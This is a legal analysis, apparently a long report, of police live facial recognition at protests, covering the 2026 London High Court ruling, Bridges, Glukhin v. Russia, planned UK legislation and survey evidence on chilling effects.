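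- The claim was about crowded places, but his reports did not measure how many people passed through each area. Chiswick said that a hotspot in Thornton Heath produced about 9 faces a minute and one at the Westfield shopping centre about 97, while busy places such as Tower Bridge and Tate Modern would not qualify.
- The claimants accepted that police could scan crowds at football grounds and public events, and did not explain why crowds elsewhere were different.

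The second reason is valid but incomplete. A rule allowing cameras on every street would be entirely predictable, but Lord Sumption's test is whether the scope of a power depends in practice on the will of the people using it. If most streets qualify, the map does little to limit which ones police choose, so the estimates had some bearing on the test. The judges answered that other parts of the policy constrain the choice.

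### Why the judges upheld the policy

The claimants said that "operational experience" was too subjective, like the hunches in *Gillan*. The High Court disagreed because the policy ties that experience to the specific question of whether an area is in the worst quarter for crime or rising crime. It also read the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied through a chain of command with written applications and logs. No police force could list in advance every consideration that might affect such a judgment.

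A harder question was whether the people on the list needed a connection to the place. The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, pointed out that police could look in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges replied that some categories do depend on the hotspot. If police choose a place because of thefts, they can list theft suspects sought by the local command. The police conceded that three other categories have no such link: suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and high-risk offenders under supervision.

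The judges accepted those categories because of the policy's other safeguards. They reasoned that if some names on the list justify a scan, adding others makes no difference to innocent passers-by. But they overlooked laboratory tests, cited in the same judgment, in which the longer list produced more false alerts, so each additional name slightly raises the chance that police will stop the wrong person.

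The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, took part in the case and supplied figures that are also relevant to the link between list and place. Over the 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, lists held an average of 15,537 people, and positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the list, or about nine people. Police evidently expect very few of the people on a list to walk past. The claimants also noticed that some lists from different locations were exactly the same length, which suggested that police had reused them. The judges agreed that this might have happened, but said it concerned how police applied the policy, not whether the policy was clear.

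The judges' last main reason concerned proportionality. Squires argued that telling officers to act proportionately merely restates the law. The judges thought the policy did more, because it gives examples of sensitive places and sets out a step-by-step assessment. They also noted that, unlike in *Bridges*, Squires had not named a specific missing safeguard. They dismissed the claim on all three articles.

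The Commission had urged the judges to regard the technology as more intrusive than in 2020, since police now scan far more people and governments elsewhere might use such tools to suppress dissent. The judges answered that the method was essentially the same and that the police had no interest in most of the people they scanned. This affected the result because a more intrusive technique would have needed more precise rules.

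### Questions the case did not settle

Thompson and Carlo had argued only legality, so the judges considered proportionality only as part of the instructions to officers. They did not decide whether it is reasonable to scan 13,000 people, roughly the average for each of those 130 deployments, to find nine.

The claimants also did not rely on the equality duty, one of the grounds on which Bridges had won. They suggested that police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the court found the argument too weakly supported to decide. It accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the quality of law test, so a later claimant with better evidence could raise the argument again.

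They did raise permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, but the judges declined to consider them because doing so "would involve speculation". The Croydon pilot had been running for more than three months by the time of the hearing. In June, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the force planned similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Large marches regularly pass through the West End, and a camera installed there for months could scan one even if police had not put it there for that purpose. That makes it harder to apply rules written for single deployments.

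### Two marches under the London rules

The policy does not forbid live scans at protests. It tells authorising officers to consider freedom of expression and assembly when they use the cameras to police a demonstration, such as one that will pass through a crime hotspot. They must also consider the risk of a chilling effect, where people give up a lawful activity because they fear the consequences of being watched. A separate list of inherently sensitive places includes clinics, places of worship, schools and polling stations, but not protests.

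The officer then has to consider whether the scan is likely to achieve a permitted aim, whether police could achieve that aim by less intrusive means, and whether the benefit outweighs the interference. If less intrusive means would work, the officer should refuse. The interference weighs more heavily the more people it affects.

If a march of 100,000 people crosses a crime hotspot, police may still place cameras there or on nearby access routes. They cannot put someone on the watchlist merely for organising the march, which the old South Wales wording might have allowed. The types of offence they can approve for a hotspot include damage to property and terrorism, but not public order offences as a category. An activist suspected of spraying paint on a building could therefore be listed. So could someone who missed a court hearing over a blocked road, because people wanted by the courts are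 eligible whatever their offence.

The police would have most trouble with the second question. Hotspots last for months, so officers could usually scan the same street a day later without 100,000 marchers in it. If they insisted on scanning during the march because they expected wanted people to attend, they would be targeting the march, and it is doubtful that the hotspot rule would still cover them.

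It would be easier to treat the march as a protective security operation. The police need only expect the public to attend and have intelligence that a threat to public safety is likely. They used this rule for the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, and its wording also covers demonstrations. Intelligence that somebody planned to attack the marchers would be enough. Police could then put cameras at the event itself.

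This use also has a longer list of eligible people, including anyone with a conviction or caution under the Terrorism Act 2000, even if police suspect no new offence. The Act makes it a crime to publicly display an article in a way that suggests support for a banned organisation, so an old conviction over a placard could put a peaceful marcher on the list. One stated aim is to deter or disrupt the attendance of people who pose a threat. That is an ordinary aim at a carnival, but at a demonstration it means discouraging some people from exercising the right of assembly.

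Under the High Court's reasoning, both scans would probably have a clear enough legal basis. The claimants had not objected to scans at public events under the protective security rule, so the case did not test how that rule applies to a protest. Whether police use the cameras therefore depends mostly on whether the authorising officer judges the scan proportionate. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) calls that assessment "a real and effective safeguard". Officers must record their reasons, which a court can examine later, but the authorising officer belongs to the force that wants the scan. The force scanned faces near the anti-immigration march in May, 25 days after the judgment.

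### Critics of the ruling and the police reply

William Page, a law academic at Birmingham writing for the legal blog Inforrm, argues that the narrow claim left the legality of the London policy resting on an incomplete analysis. He thinks the claimants missed an opportunity by barely arguing discrimination, and that telling police to consider the effect on protected groups does little to stop them from choosing locations in a discriminatory way. He also considers the reuse of watchlists serious, since police are supposed to compile each list for a particular deployment. He wants the policy amended for permanent cameras.

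These criticisms are mostly fair, but they apply more to the claim than to the judges, who could decide only what the parties had argued. A challenge to proportionality would also have been difficult. In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal had given very little weight to the effect on a passer-by whose face is scanned and who hears nothing more, and the High Court would have had to follow that or distinguish it.

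The Commission accepts that responsible use of live facial recognition can help to prevent crime, but says that police should need a stronger justification to use it at protests. The High Court replied that this might be important but was not the question it had to decide. As a result, the London rules treat the risk to protest as one factor among several, and no court has decided whether that is enough.

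The police argued that the public would expect them to use their experience to choose locations, and that they go where they are likely to find wanted people, whether or not the place is crowded. After the judgment, Clarke reported for the radio station LBC that the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, denied that the force had expanded its use of the technology too quickly. The ruling supports the police on the clarity of their rules, but the judges expressly left the pace of expansion to others.

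### The appeal and the promised statute

Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case. By early December 2026, no decision on permission to appeal had been reported. Meanwhile, the judgment stands, and other forces can model their policies on one that has survived a challenge.

Parliament may change the rules before an appeal could. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026, and the department promised a response within 12 weeks. In June, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of the minimum human rights protections they wanted in the new law, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported. In July, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a parliamentary committee that the policy was not settled, according to Biometric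 Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

The response came on 4 November, about six months late. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office said it intended to create specific statutory powers and duties for police and other public bodies, along with an independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. The government also plans a binding code of practice and independent testing for bias.

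The announcement's main limit is that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office says this means officers may use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. Bridges's lawyers had proposed a stricter test, requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought would be there. With 15,000 or more people on a list, officers could honestly believe that one of them might be in almost any busy part of London. The rule would restrict police much more if it required evidence about particular people or a minimum number of expected matches.

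A statute would give police a firmer legal basis and, through the new body, add outside supervision that the London policy lacks. It would not by itself make scans at protests harder to justify. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plans in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but said that live facial recognition conflicts directly with rights including peaceful assembly. He asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would look like, whether the new body would have enough resources, and which rules would be in the Act and which in the code. The last question matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

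The government plans to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not put before Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, MPs opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026).

Some members of the House of Lords had already proposed a rule specifically for demonstrations. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces their amendment of 15 January 2026. Before imposing conditions on a march or assembly, a senior officer would have to confirm that police would not use live facial recognition. The ban would end once both Houses had approved a new code of practice. It would cover only protests on which police impose conditions, but at those protests the authorising officer could no longer decide whether to use the technology. The Home Office's November announcement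 contained no separate rule for protests.

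## When identifying a protester is necessary in a democratic society

Even when the rules are clear, the state must show that identifying a particular protester is necessary in a democratic society. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that point in London, but the Strasbourg Court had already considered it in *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023. That was the first ruling on facial recognition by an international tribunal, according to Monika Zalnieriute's note on the case in the *American Journal of International Law* (2023).

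### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

On 12 August 2019 Russian police arrested Konstantin Kotov, a political activist, for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events, a crime that carried up to five years in prison. The arrest caused a public outcry. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground without being stopped, carrying a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov that held a banner about the charge.

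The next day the underground's anti-extremism police found pictures and a video of the protest on a public Telegram channel. These did not include Glukhin's name, but the unit identified him in less than two days and also found his home address. Officers went there on the morning of 30 August, when he was out, and arrested him at an underground station about an hour later. He said they told him that the facial recognition cameras had found him. The police kept no record of using the software, but the judges accepted that the police had used it twice, first on the Telegram images and then live on the underground.

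Russian law lets people demonstrate alone without telling the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, so Glukhin should have given notice. It fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283), the maximum for the offence. The Moscow City Court upheld the conviction and considered it irrelevant that the protest had been peaceful. Three days after the arrest, the anti-extremism unit also asked for recordings from 22 cameras at another station, as part of an inquiry into extremism at mass public events.

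### Why the fine was unjustified

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with freedom of expression first, and its conclusion shaped the rest of the case. Glukhin was expressing an opinion on a matter of public interest, and the Convention leaves states little room to restrict such expression. The judges doubted he could have foreseen that "quickly (de)assembled object" would cover a piece of cardboard, but did not base their decision on this.

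The judges said that even if the law was clear enough, the authorities had not shown the tolerance they owed to a peaceful protest. Glukhin had done nothing wrong except fail to give notice of his protest. The Russian courts gave no other relevant reason for punishing him, and that breach was not enough without some aggravating element.

The judges contrasted this with *Kudrevičius and Others v. Lithuania* (2015), in which the Grand Chamber had accepted the convictions of farmers who blocked main roads. States may therefore punish people for what they do during a protest, but failing to file a form is not enough to justify punishing someone who has harmed nobody.

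### The argument on facial recognition

Judges normally decide whether a measure had a proper legal basis before asking whether it was necessary. In *Glukhin* they said they could not separate the two questions, so they examined them together. They rejected one of the laws Russia relied on because it allowed this kind of investigation only for crimes, and Glukhin's offence was administrative. They accepted that other laws gave the police some legal basis, and assumed that the aim was to prevent crime.

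1. Personal data need strong safeguards when police process them automatically, especially as the technology keeps improving.
2. Matching Glukhin's face was "particularly intrusive". It therefore needed a high level of justification, and live matching needed the highest.
3. The data showed that he had taken part in a peaceful protest. They revealed his political opinion and so deserved extra protection.
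4. The seriousness of the suspected offence counts. Russian law allowed police to process biometric data for any offence, however trivial.
5. Glukhin's offence was minor and harmed nobody, and the proceedings against him had already violated his freedom of expression.
6. Using the software to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could discourage people from speaking out and assembling.
7. Searching the Telegram images for his face therefore met no pressing social need, and using live cameras to arrest him was even harder to justify.

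The seven judges unanimously found violations of Articles 8 and 10. They awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

The Court probably ruled for Glukhin mainly because it found his offence minor and harmless. If Russia had no good reason to punish him, it had no good reason to track him down by any method. An officer who recognised him from the Telegram video would have been helping the same unjustified prosecution. It is therefore hard to say how much facial recognition affected the result. The Court also did not consider whether police could have identified him in a less intrusive way.

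The judges explained only briefly why live matching is worse. They cited the Council of Europe's 2021 guidelines, which call for a democratic debate on live facial recognition in places open to the public, and possibly a moratorium. The guidelines concern everyone who might walk past a camera, whereas the judges were assessing what police had done to one man they were looking for. Live matching was worse for him because it let officers find him in time to arrest him.

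The judges took the point about seriousness from *P.N. v. Germany* (2020). In that case, the Court had accepted that German police could take the fingerprints and photographs of a repeat offender suspected of handling a stolen bicycle. A fairly minor crime can therefore justify collecting identification data when other factors, such as a criminal record, support it. Glukhin's case had no such factor, and both the protest and the more intrusive method counted against the state.

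### What the judges declined to decide

The judges said that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. They considered only whether the police were justified in processing Glukhin's data, and expressly declined to rule on whether facial recognition can be justified in general.

In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights quoted two positions stricter than its own but adopted neither as a general rule. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had recommended in 2020 that states never use facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly. The European Data Protection Board had said that remote biometric identification in public spaces has no place in a democratic society. However, the Court's conclusion that using facial recognition on Glukhin was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a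 democratic society" comes close to the Board's wording.

The judges also did not rule on the quality of Russian law, though they had "strong doubts" about it. One provision let the authorities process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could cover any court case. The law did not limit when or why police could use facial recognition, or whom they could target. The Russian government did not point to any authorisation procedure, supervision or remedy.

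*Glukhin* therefore gives lawmakers a useful list of what a law on facial recognition should contain. But the judges based the violation on necessity and did not decide which omissions would make such a law inadequate, so a government whose rules are better than Russia's but still incomplete cannot tell from the judgment whether they are good enough.

The judges also heard very little in Russia's defence. The government stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022, and had earlier argued essentially that Glukhin had committed an offence and that the police had acted lawfully. A fuller defence could, for example, have explained why the government needs to enforce notification rules. Such arguments would hardly have saved Russia, but because it did not make them, the Court did not have to answer the best case for the other side.

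### Changing one fact at a time

If Glukhin had smashed a ticket barrier during his protest, punishing him would not have been an obvious violation of his freedom of expression, so police would have had a legitimate reason to look for him. Searching existing footage for his face alone would probably have been justified if the damage was reasonably serious. Even the UN report, which strongly opposes facial recognition at assemblies, accepts that police may use existing recordings to identify participants suspected of serious crimes.

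Whether police may identify peaceful people marching next to a violent person is a harder question. In *Glukhin* the Court looked at what the applicant himself had done, which suggests that other people's violence would not justify identifying a peaceful marcher. A government could reply that in *Catt* the Court let police collect information about a peaceful man because he associated himself with a violent group. But *Catt* concerned officers' written reports, and in *Glukhin* the Court required a higher level of justification for face matching.

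*Glukhin* also leaves open whether blocking a road can justify using facial recognition to identify a protester. The judges listed obstructing traffic, alongside damage and violence, among the things Glukhin had not done. They did not say that obstruction would be enough, and some obstruction is trivial. This is one of the judgment's most important open questions because sitting in the road is such a common form of protest.

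If police had evidence that a man wanted for murder would join a peaceful march of 100,000 people, and used live facial recognition to find him, he would probably lose a later legal complaint. His alleged offence is very serious, and although police would learn that he attended the march, that would not be why they wanted him.

The other marchers would have a better complaint, but *Glukhin* is of little direct help to them because the police in that case were looking for the applicant. The most useful source is the Council of Europe guidelines, under which the place and timing of a live scan must show that it is strictly necessary. Police would need to explain why they expected the man at the march and why they could not arrest him somewhere else. A watchlist of him and a few others they had reason to expect would be much easier to defend than the list of 17,314 faces that the Metropolitan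 Police used near the march in May 2026.

If Russia had required a judge's approval for every search, deleted the data promptly and set up an independent supervisor, but had still let police use facial recognition to investigate failure to notify a protest, there would be no doubts about the quality of its law. Russia should still lose, because there would be no pressing social need to track down a harmless protester. This matters for countries that respond to criticism of facial recognition by passing a law, as the British government plans to do, because even a detailed law can permit uses that are not necessary.

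A government might instead try to classify the offence as more serious. Russia had already done so for people like Kotov, who faced prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. The judges gave some weight to the fact that Glukhin's offence was administrative and not criminal, but most of their reasons concerned his conduct and would apply equally to a peaceful protester who had broken the rules several times.

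Police kept screenshots of Glukhin and used them as evidence. A live scan that instantly deleted every other face on the underground would not have helped him, because police were looking for him and would still have arrested him.

It would make a considerable difference to the other passengers. The state would keep nothing about them, and no officer would learn that they had been there. The concern about revealing political opinions would also be much weaker. The software would still have briefly measured the faces of many people who had done nothing wrong. But if judges consider each person separately, it is difficult to see how such a scan could be disproportionate for anyone who was not on the list.

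### Do many small intrusions add up?

English courts ask four questions to decide whether a measure is necessary: whether its aim is important enough, whether it is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether it strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), Edward Bridges disputed only the balance. The Court of Appeal took the view that a negligible impact on each person does not carry more weight because many people are affected.

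The lower court had found that balance fair. South Wales Police had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a limited area. The scan on the Cardiff shopping street led to two arrests. At the arms fair, the system identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before. Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, objected that the court had weighed these benefits against the effect on Bridges alone, rather than on everyone the cameras had scanned.

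The Court of Appeal replied that Bridges had complained only about his own rights on two occasions. It added that including the others would not have helped him, because the effect on each of them was just as negligible, and a very light impact does not become heavier because other people experience it too.

This view has some merit because privacy is an individual right, and someone scanned in a crowd of 100,000 loses no more of it than someone scanned in a crowd of 100. Adding up the intrusions on each person would also produce strange results, because enough trivial inconveniences could outweigh almost any benefit, including catching a murderer.

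But the court's approach adds up the benefits of scanning and not the burdens on the people scanned, so it is hard to use it to show that a scheme is proportionate. Judges count in full the benefit to the whole community of arresting a dangerous person. In the 130 London deployments that the Equality and Human Rights Commission analysed for the High Court case of 2026, police scanned roughly 1,400 people for each positive identification. Under the court's approach, the burden on passers-by would carry the same weight if police had scanned 140,000 people for each one.

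The European Data Protection Board takes the opposite view to the Court of Appeal. It said in its guidelines that an interference becomes more intense when the law covers everyone without distinction, or when the processing affects a significant part of the population. The Strasbourg judges quoted these guidelines in *Glukhin* without saying whether they agreed.

The Court of Appeal also seems inconsistent about the number of people scanned. When it considered how precise the rules had to be, it treated the large number of innocent people scanned as one reason why live facial recognition is more intrusive than ordinary photography. Yet it gave that number no weight when it decided whether the scanning was justified.

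The objection to the ruling seems right, although strictly multiplying the impact by the number of people scanned would also be a mistake. A reasonable approach is to treat that number as a measure of how intrusive an operation is, and to demand a greater benefit as it rises. The London policy already includes a similar instruction to officers, which the High Court cited in 2026 as a safeguard that recognised concerns about "sheer numbers". But the court also repeated the Court of Appeal's remark that a negligible impact does not become weightier because other people share it. A marcher who brings an Article 8 claim could therefore find that the judge disregards the size of the crowd, even though the officer had to consider it.

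*Bridges* leaves a future claimant several ways around this problem:

- The Court of Appeal had already found the scans unlawful because the rules were too vague. It said that it did not strictly need to decide whether they were proportionate, so later judges have more freedom to disagree.
- It accepted that, when someone challenges a general measure such as a policy or a statute, it may well be right to count everyone affected. Thompson and Carlo challenged a policy, but they did not argue proportionality, so the High Court never had to do that calculation.
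- It weighed only private life. Bridges had been protesting outside the arms fair, but the court did not have to decide whether the scan there unjustifiably restricted his freedom of expression or assembly.

*Glukhin*, decided three years after *Bridges*, gives claimants a further argument. It requires the highest level of justification for live facial recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the view in *Bridges* that a scan has a negligible effect. The two rulings are consistent if the higher standard protects only the person police are looking for. But the guidelines the Strasbourg judges relied on were concerned with everyone in a public place, so a broader reading is at least arguable.

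The High Court did not explore this in 2026. The judges rejected the argument that the technology had become more intrusive since *Bridges* without mentioning *Glukhin*, although English courts must take relevant Strasbourg judgments into account. An appeal court could usefully fill this gap.

### How far does the ruling reach?

Campaigners have read *Glukhin* as a strong statement against using facial recognition at protests. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group that took part in the case, welcomed the ruling the same day in *European Court of Human Rights: Groundbreaking ruling on facial recognition* (2023) and hoped it would support the group's campaign for a moratorium on biometric technologies.

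The judges' conclusion best supports this reading. They condemned the use of facial recognition on someone exercising his freedom of expression, and did not add that better safeguards would have made it acceptable. But they said this about Glukhin's case, after declining to rule on the technology in general. Barbora Bukovská, the group's law and policy director, was herself asking for a moratorium until proper safeguards were in place, rather than a permanent ban.

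Zalnieriute fears that the ruling will instead make mass facial recognition look legitimate. She accuses the Court of "procedural fetishism", meaning that it focuses on safeguards and avoids asking whether governments should have a surveillance power at all. By listing the procedures Russia lacked, the Court suggests that the technology is acceptable once they exist. By stressing that Glukhin caused no trouble, it suggests that police may use the technology against protesters who do. She also suspects that the judges were strict because the case was about Russia, and that they would be more lenient with a Western democracy.

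On the blog Strasbourg Observers, Cristina Cocito (2024) draws a similar but milder conclusion. The judges considered the technology highly intrusive but did not find it inherently incompatible with human rights. She suggests that their silence on that question may even mean that the Convention does not require a ban on live facial recognition.

Zalnieriute is right that the judges accepted the technology in principle, since their remarks about crime and terrorism are hard to read any other way. But her criticism gives too little weight to the main reason for the decision. Russia lost because it had no pressing social need to identify Glukhin, and better procedures would not have changed that.

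Her suspicion of a double standard is harder to assess. The United Kingdom lost *S. and Marper*, *Gaughran* and *Catt* because the Court found that keeping people's data was disproportionate, so the judges are willing to be strict with democracies about police records. However, those cases did not involve scanning crowds. Her main counterexample is *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), where she argues that the Court accepted mass surveillance of communications as legitimate and examined only the safeguards. That case is closer to live facial recognition because it also concerned the data of many people who were not suspects.

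She also describes an April 2022 ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that searching for faces after an event was "absolutely necessary" in criminal investigations because of the amount of data available to police. In *Glukhin*, the Strasbourg judges instead asked how intrusive the method was and whether the offence was serious enough to justify it. Almost every investigation now involves too many images for officers to check by hand, so the French reasoning would justify facial recognition in nearly all of them. If French police used footage of a peaceful march to identify someone over a missing notification, that person would have a good case under *Glukhin*, however many images the police had.

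The third possibility is that *Glukhin* decided little beyond its own facts. He was a lone protester accused of a trivial offence under very broad laws, and his government had stopped defending itself. Palmiotto and Menéndez González (2023), in *Facial recognition technology, democracy and human rights*, accept that the decision is important but argue that it left crucial questions unanswered. Cocito points out that the judges did not examine in detail how live and retrospective facial recognition affect privacy differently. The judges also wanted the law to define who may be targeted, although a live system scans everyone who passes. A government that had scanned a large march for suspected violent criminals could distinguish its case from Glukhin's on almost every point.

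The facts of Glukhin's case were unusual, but the judges' reasons apply beyond them and support at least one firm rule: police may not use facial recognition to track down and punish someone whose only offence is a peaceful, harmless protest held without the required notice. This applies to searches of existing footage as well as to live cameras, and a well-drafted statute would not change it. In other cases, police need a stronger justification the more intrusive the method and the less serious the suspected offence. The judgment offers much less protection to a marcher whom police scan but never approach, because the judges weighed only what the police had done to Glukhin.

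## Deterrence from protest as a legal harm

Police cameras can keep people away from a protest even if they identify no one there. Lawyers call this the chilling effect, and courts find it difficult to deal with because the police have not scanned the faces of those who stayed at home or done anything else to them. The people who did march cannot know how many others would have joined them.

Complaints about the chilling effect often combine three claims: that people say they would stay away from protests, that they do stay away, and that the state is responsible. A survey can support only the first. Showing that people do stay away requires attendance figures or a credible account from someone who missed a particular march. Responsibility is partly a legal question, because people also avoid marches for fear of counter-protesters or of an employer seeing them on the news.

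### How Articles 10 and 11 treat deterrence

A government can restrict the right to protest without banning or breaking up a march. In *Ezelin v. France* (1991), the Strasbourg Court held that a penalty imposed after a protest also restricts this right, in that case a reprimand for a lawyer who had attended a demonstration in Guadeloupe. Otherwise, a government could allow every march and punish the marchers the next day, which would soon deter people from coming.

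In *Bączkowski and Others v. Poland* (2007), Warsaw's authorities had refused permission for a march for equality in June 2005. The march went ahead, and an appeal body overturned the refusal only afterwards. The Court found a violation of Article 11 because the marchers had taken a risk by defying an official ban, and the refusal could have discouraged others from joining them.

The Court applied similar reasoning to Swedish security police files in *Segerstedt-Wiberg*. The applicants had produced no specific evidence of how the files had hindered their political activities. But the judges held that storing information about someone's political opinions and activities automatically violates Articles 10 and 11 if it is unjustified under Article 8. A protester who wins on privacy in such a case therefore does not have to prove deterrence separately.

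In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights examined the fine under Article 10 but took account of principles from its Article 11 cases, as it had done with earlier one-person demonstrations in Russia. It considered facial recognition under Article 8, where one of its reasons was that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect" on freedom of expression and assembly. ARTICLE 19 had told the Court that the effect was strong, but the judges cited no survey or attendance figures for it.

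A possible deterrent effect was enough because the case did not depend on it. Russia already had to justify searching for Glukhin's face and arresting him, and deterrence only made the interference more serious. Russia also had very little to weigh against that interference, since the judges had just found no good reason to punish him. Requiring proof of deterrence would have been unrealistic anyway, because police files don't record people who stay at home.

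This reasoning is weaker when the state has a strong aim. If police were looking for someone who planned to attack the march, a court would probably want to know how many people the cameras were likely to deter. The judges' remark also concerned identifying and arresting protesters. Walking past a camera that deletes the data at once is less frightening, so a court could reasonably ask for more evidence that such cameras keep people at home.

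### What the United Nations asks of governments

Two UN documents go further than the Strasbourg judges. The judges quoted one of them in *Glukhin*, a report by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) called *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020). The other, *General comment No. 37* (2020), interprets the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor compliance with that treaty. Neither document binds national courts, but judges can use both as guidance.

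The High Commissioner treats facial recognition at an assembly as mass and indiscriminate interference. Authorities should generally not even film participants unless there are concrete signs that serious crimes are happening or about to happen. The report questions whether facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate.

Besides recommending that states never use it to identify peaceful participants, the report sets conditions for governments that use the technology anyway:

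- An independent body, preferably a judicial one, should authorise its use at an assembly.
- Authorities should always tell people when they may be filmed or their faces matched.
- They should immediately delete all data except what they need to investigate and prosecute violent crimes.
- People should be able to see, correct and remove data that the authorities hold on them without good reason.

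London's policy largely meets the condition on notice. It falls short on authorisation, which stays within the force, and on deletion, because the force keeps its ordinary footage for a time.

The Committee says that people keep their right to privacy when they assemble in public and that facial recognition may infringe it. It does not call for a ban, but it says that someone independent must scrutinise decisions to collect participants' data, and that surveillance must never be intended to intimidate participants or people thinking of taking part.

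The Committee also extends protection to activities around the event, including travelling to and from it. This matters for the London deployment of May 2026, when the police put the cameras near the march but not along its route. Someone afraid of being scanned would gain little from that placement if they had to pass the cameras to reach the march.

The evidence behind the UN's concern is thinner than its recommendations might suggest. The High Commissioner wrote that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear being identified and suffering for it. The footnote lists a 2020 paper by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, earlier UN and European documents, and submissions from two organisations, but the report gives no figures. The Strasbourg judges quoted the passage without its footnotes. The claim is plausible, but neither the report nor the judgment shows how large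 the effect is.

### What people say they would do

The best survey figures come from the Home Office, which published *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) on the day it opened its consultation on a new law. In January 2025 researchers invited 9,676 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, drawn at random from a large panel, to answer an online questionnaire, and 3,920 gave usable answers. One question asked respondents whether knowing that police were using live facial recognition in a particular public area would affect their decision to enter it.

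| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| No effect | 67% |
| Might avoid the area or spend less time there | 17% |
| Would avoid it completely | 4% |
| More willing to enter | 8% |
| Not sure | 5% |

About one person in five expressed some reluctance, more than twice as many as said the cameras would make them keener. The sampling error on that figure is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The 40% response rate is a bigger worry, since people who distrust the authorities may also be less willing to fill in questionnaires about the police.

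People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say that they would avoid the area or consider doing so. Men, people under 35, graduates, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more likely to say that they might avoid it or spend less time there. Young people and graduates probably make up a large share of many demonstrations, so the population average may understate reluctance among likely marchers.

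The main weakness is that the question was about a public area, not a protest, and the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Being identified at a march reveals a person's politics, so people have more to fear from it than from being identified on a shopping street. But taking a different street is easy, while a committed protester who misses a march gives up something they care about. Most answers were also hypothetical. Only a quarter of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of facial recognition, and few had come across it in their own area.

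In the same survey, 64% considered live facial recognition acceptable at protests, slightly more than the 61% who accepted it in shopping centres and on high streets. Governments can cite this as evidence of public support, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because people who never demonstrate can approve of cameras at other people's marches. It should also count for little in a human rights case, since freedom of assembly matters most to people whose views the majority does not share.

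An earlier London survey is more relevant because it asked about attending events. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body, commissioned it for a report on the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2019. The survey used a weighted sample of more than 1,000 Londoners, according to the Greater London Authority. Extracts on the artists' website a-n show that fewer than one in five thought they might stay away from events where police were using live facial recognition. The Independent's *'Death knell' for facial recognition* reported that young people and people from ethnic minorities were more likely to stay away, while others said the cameras would make them feel safer.

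The two surveys agree fairly well on the size of the reluctant minority and on who belongs to it, although they were conducted almost six years apart with different questions and different people. Research in 2026 has mostly measured approval of police technology rather than deterrence. In June the Police Foundation's *New research* drew on three London focus groups, in which most participants supported more police technology if it was effective, proportionate and accountable. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports an Opinium poll in which 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition and 72% wanted the public to have a say in it. A face verification company commissioned that poll, and the published results do not cover whether people would stay away from protests.

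### Do people actually stay away?

Silkie Carlo, one of the claimants in the London case, told the High Court that she had been active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's coronation. She decided not to go after the Metropolitan Police announced that it would use live facial recognition there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because of the cameras.

Her account is first-hand and specific, but she runs an organisation that campaigns against the technology. She may be refusing on principle to let the police process her face, whereas a typical protester would worry more about what could happen afterwards. Her evidence shows that cameras can keep a committed activist away from a protest, but not how common this is.

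Protesters in Russia have much more reason to be afraid. The Strasbourg judges quoted a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, on arrests made days or months after a demonstration. The report counted 219 such arrests in 39 regions in 2018, mostly of one or two people per event, and found that police began to use the practice widely in 2020. Officers took people from their workplaces, from university classes and in one case from a school lesson. Because the authorities had a year to bring the most common protest charge, people could wait months to learn whether police had recognised them.

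OVD-Info's conclusion that these arrests intimidate potential protesters is plausible, but the report documents the arrests, not how many people stayed home because of them. The effect of the cameras would also be hard to separate from that of the penalties, since a Russian who stays home may fear a fine or prison sentence more than the facial recognition software.

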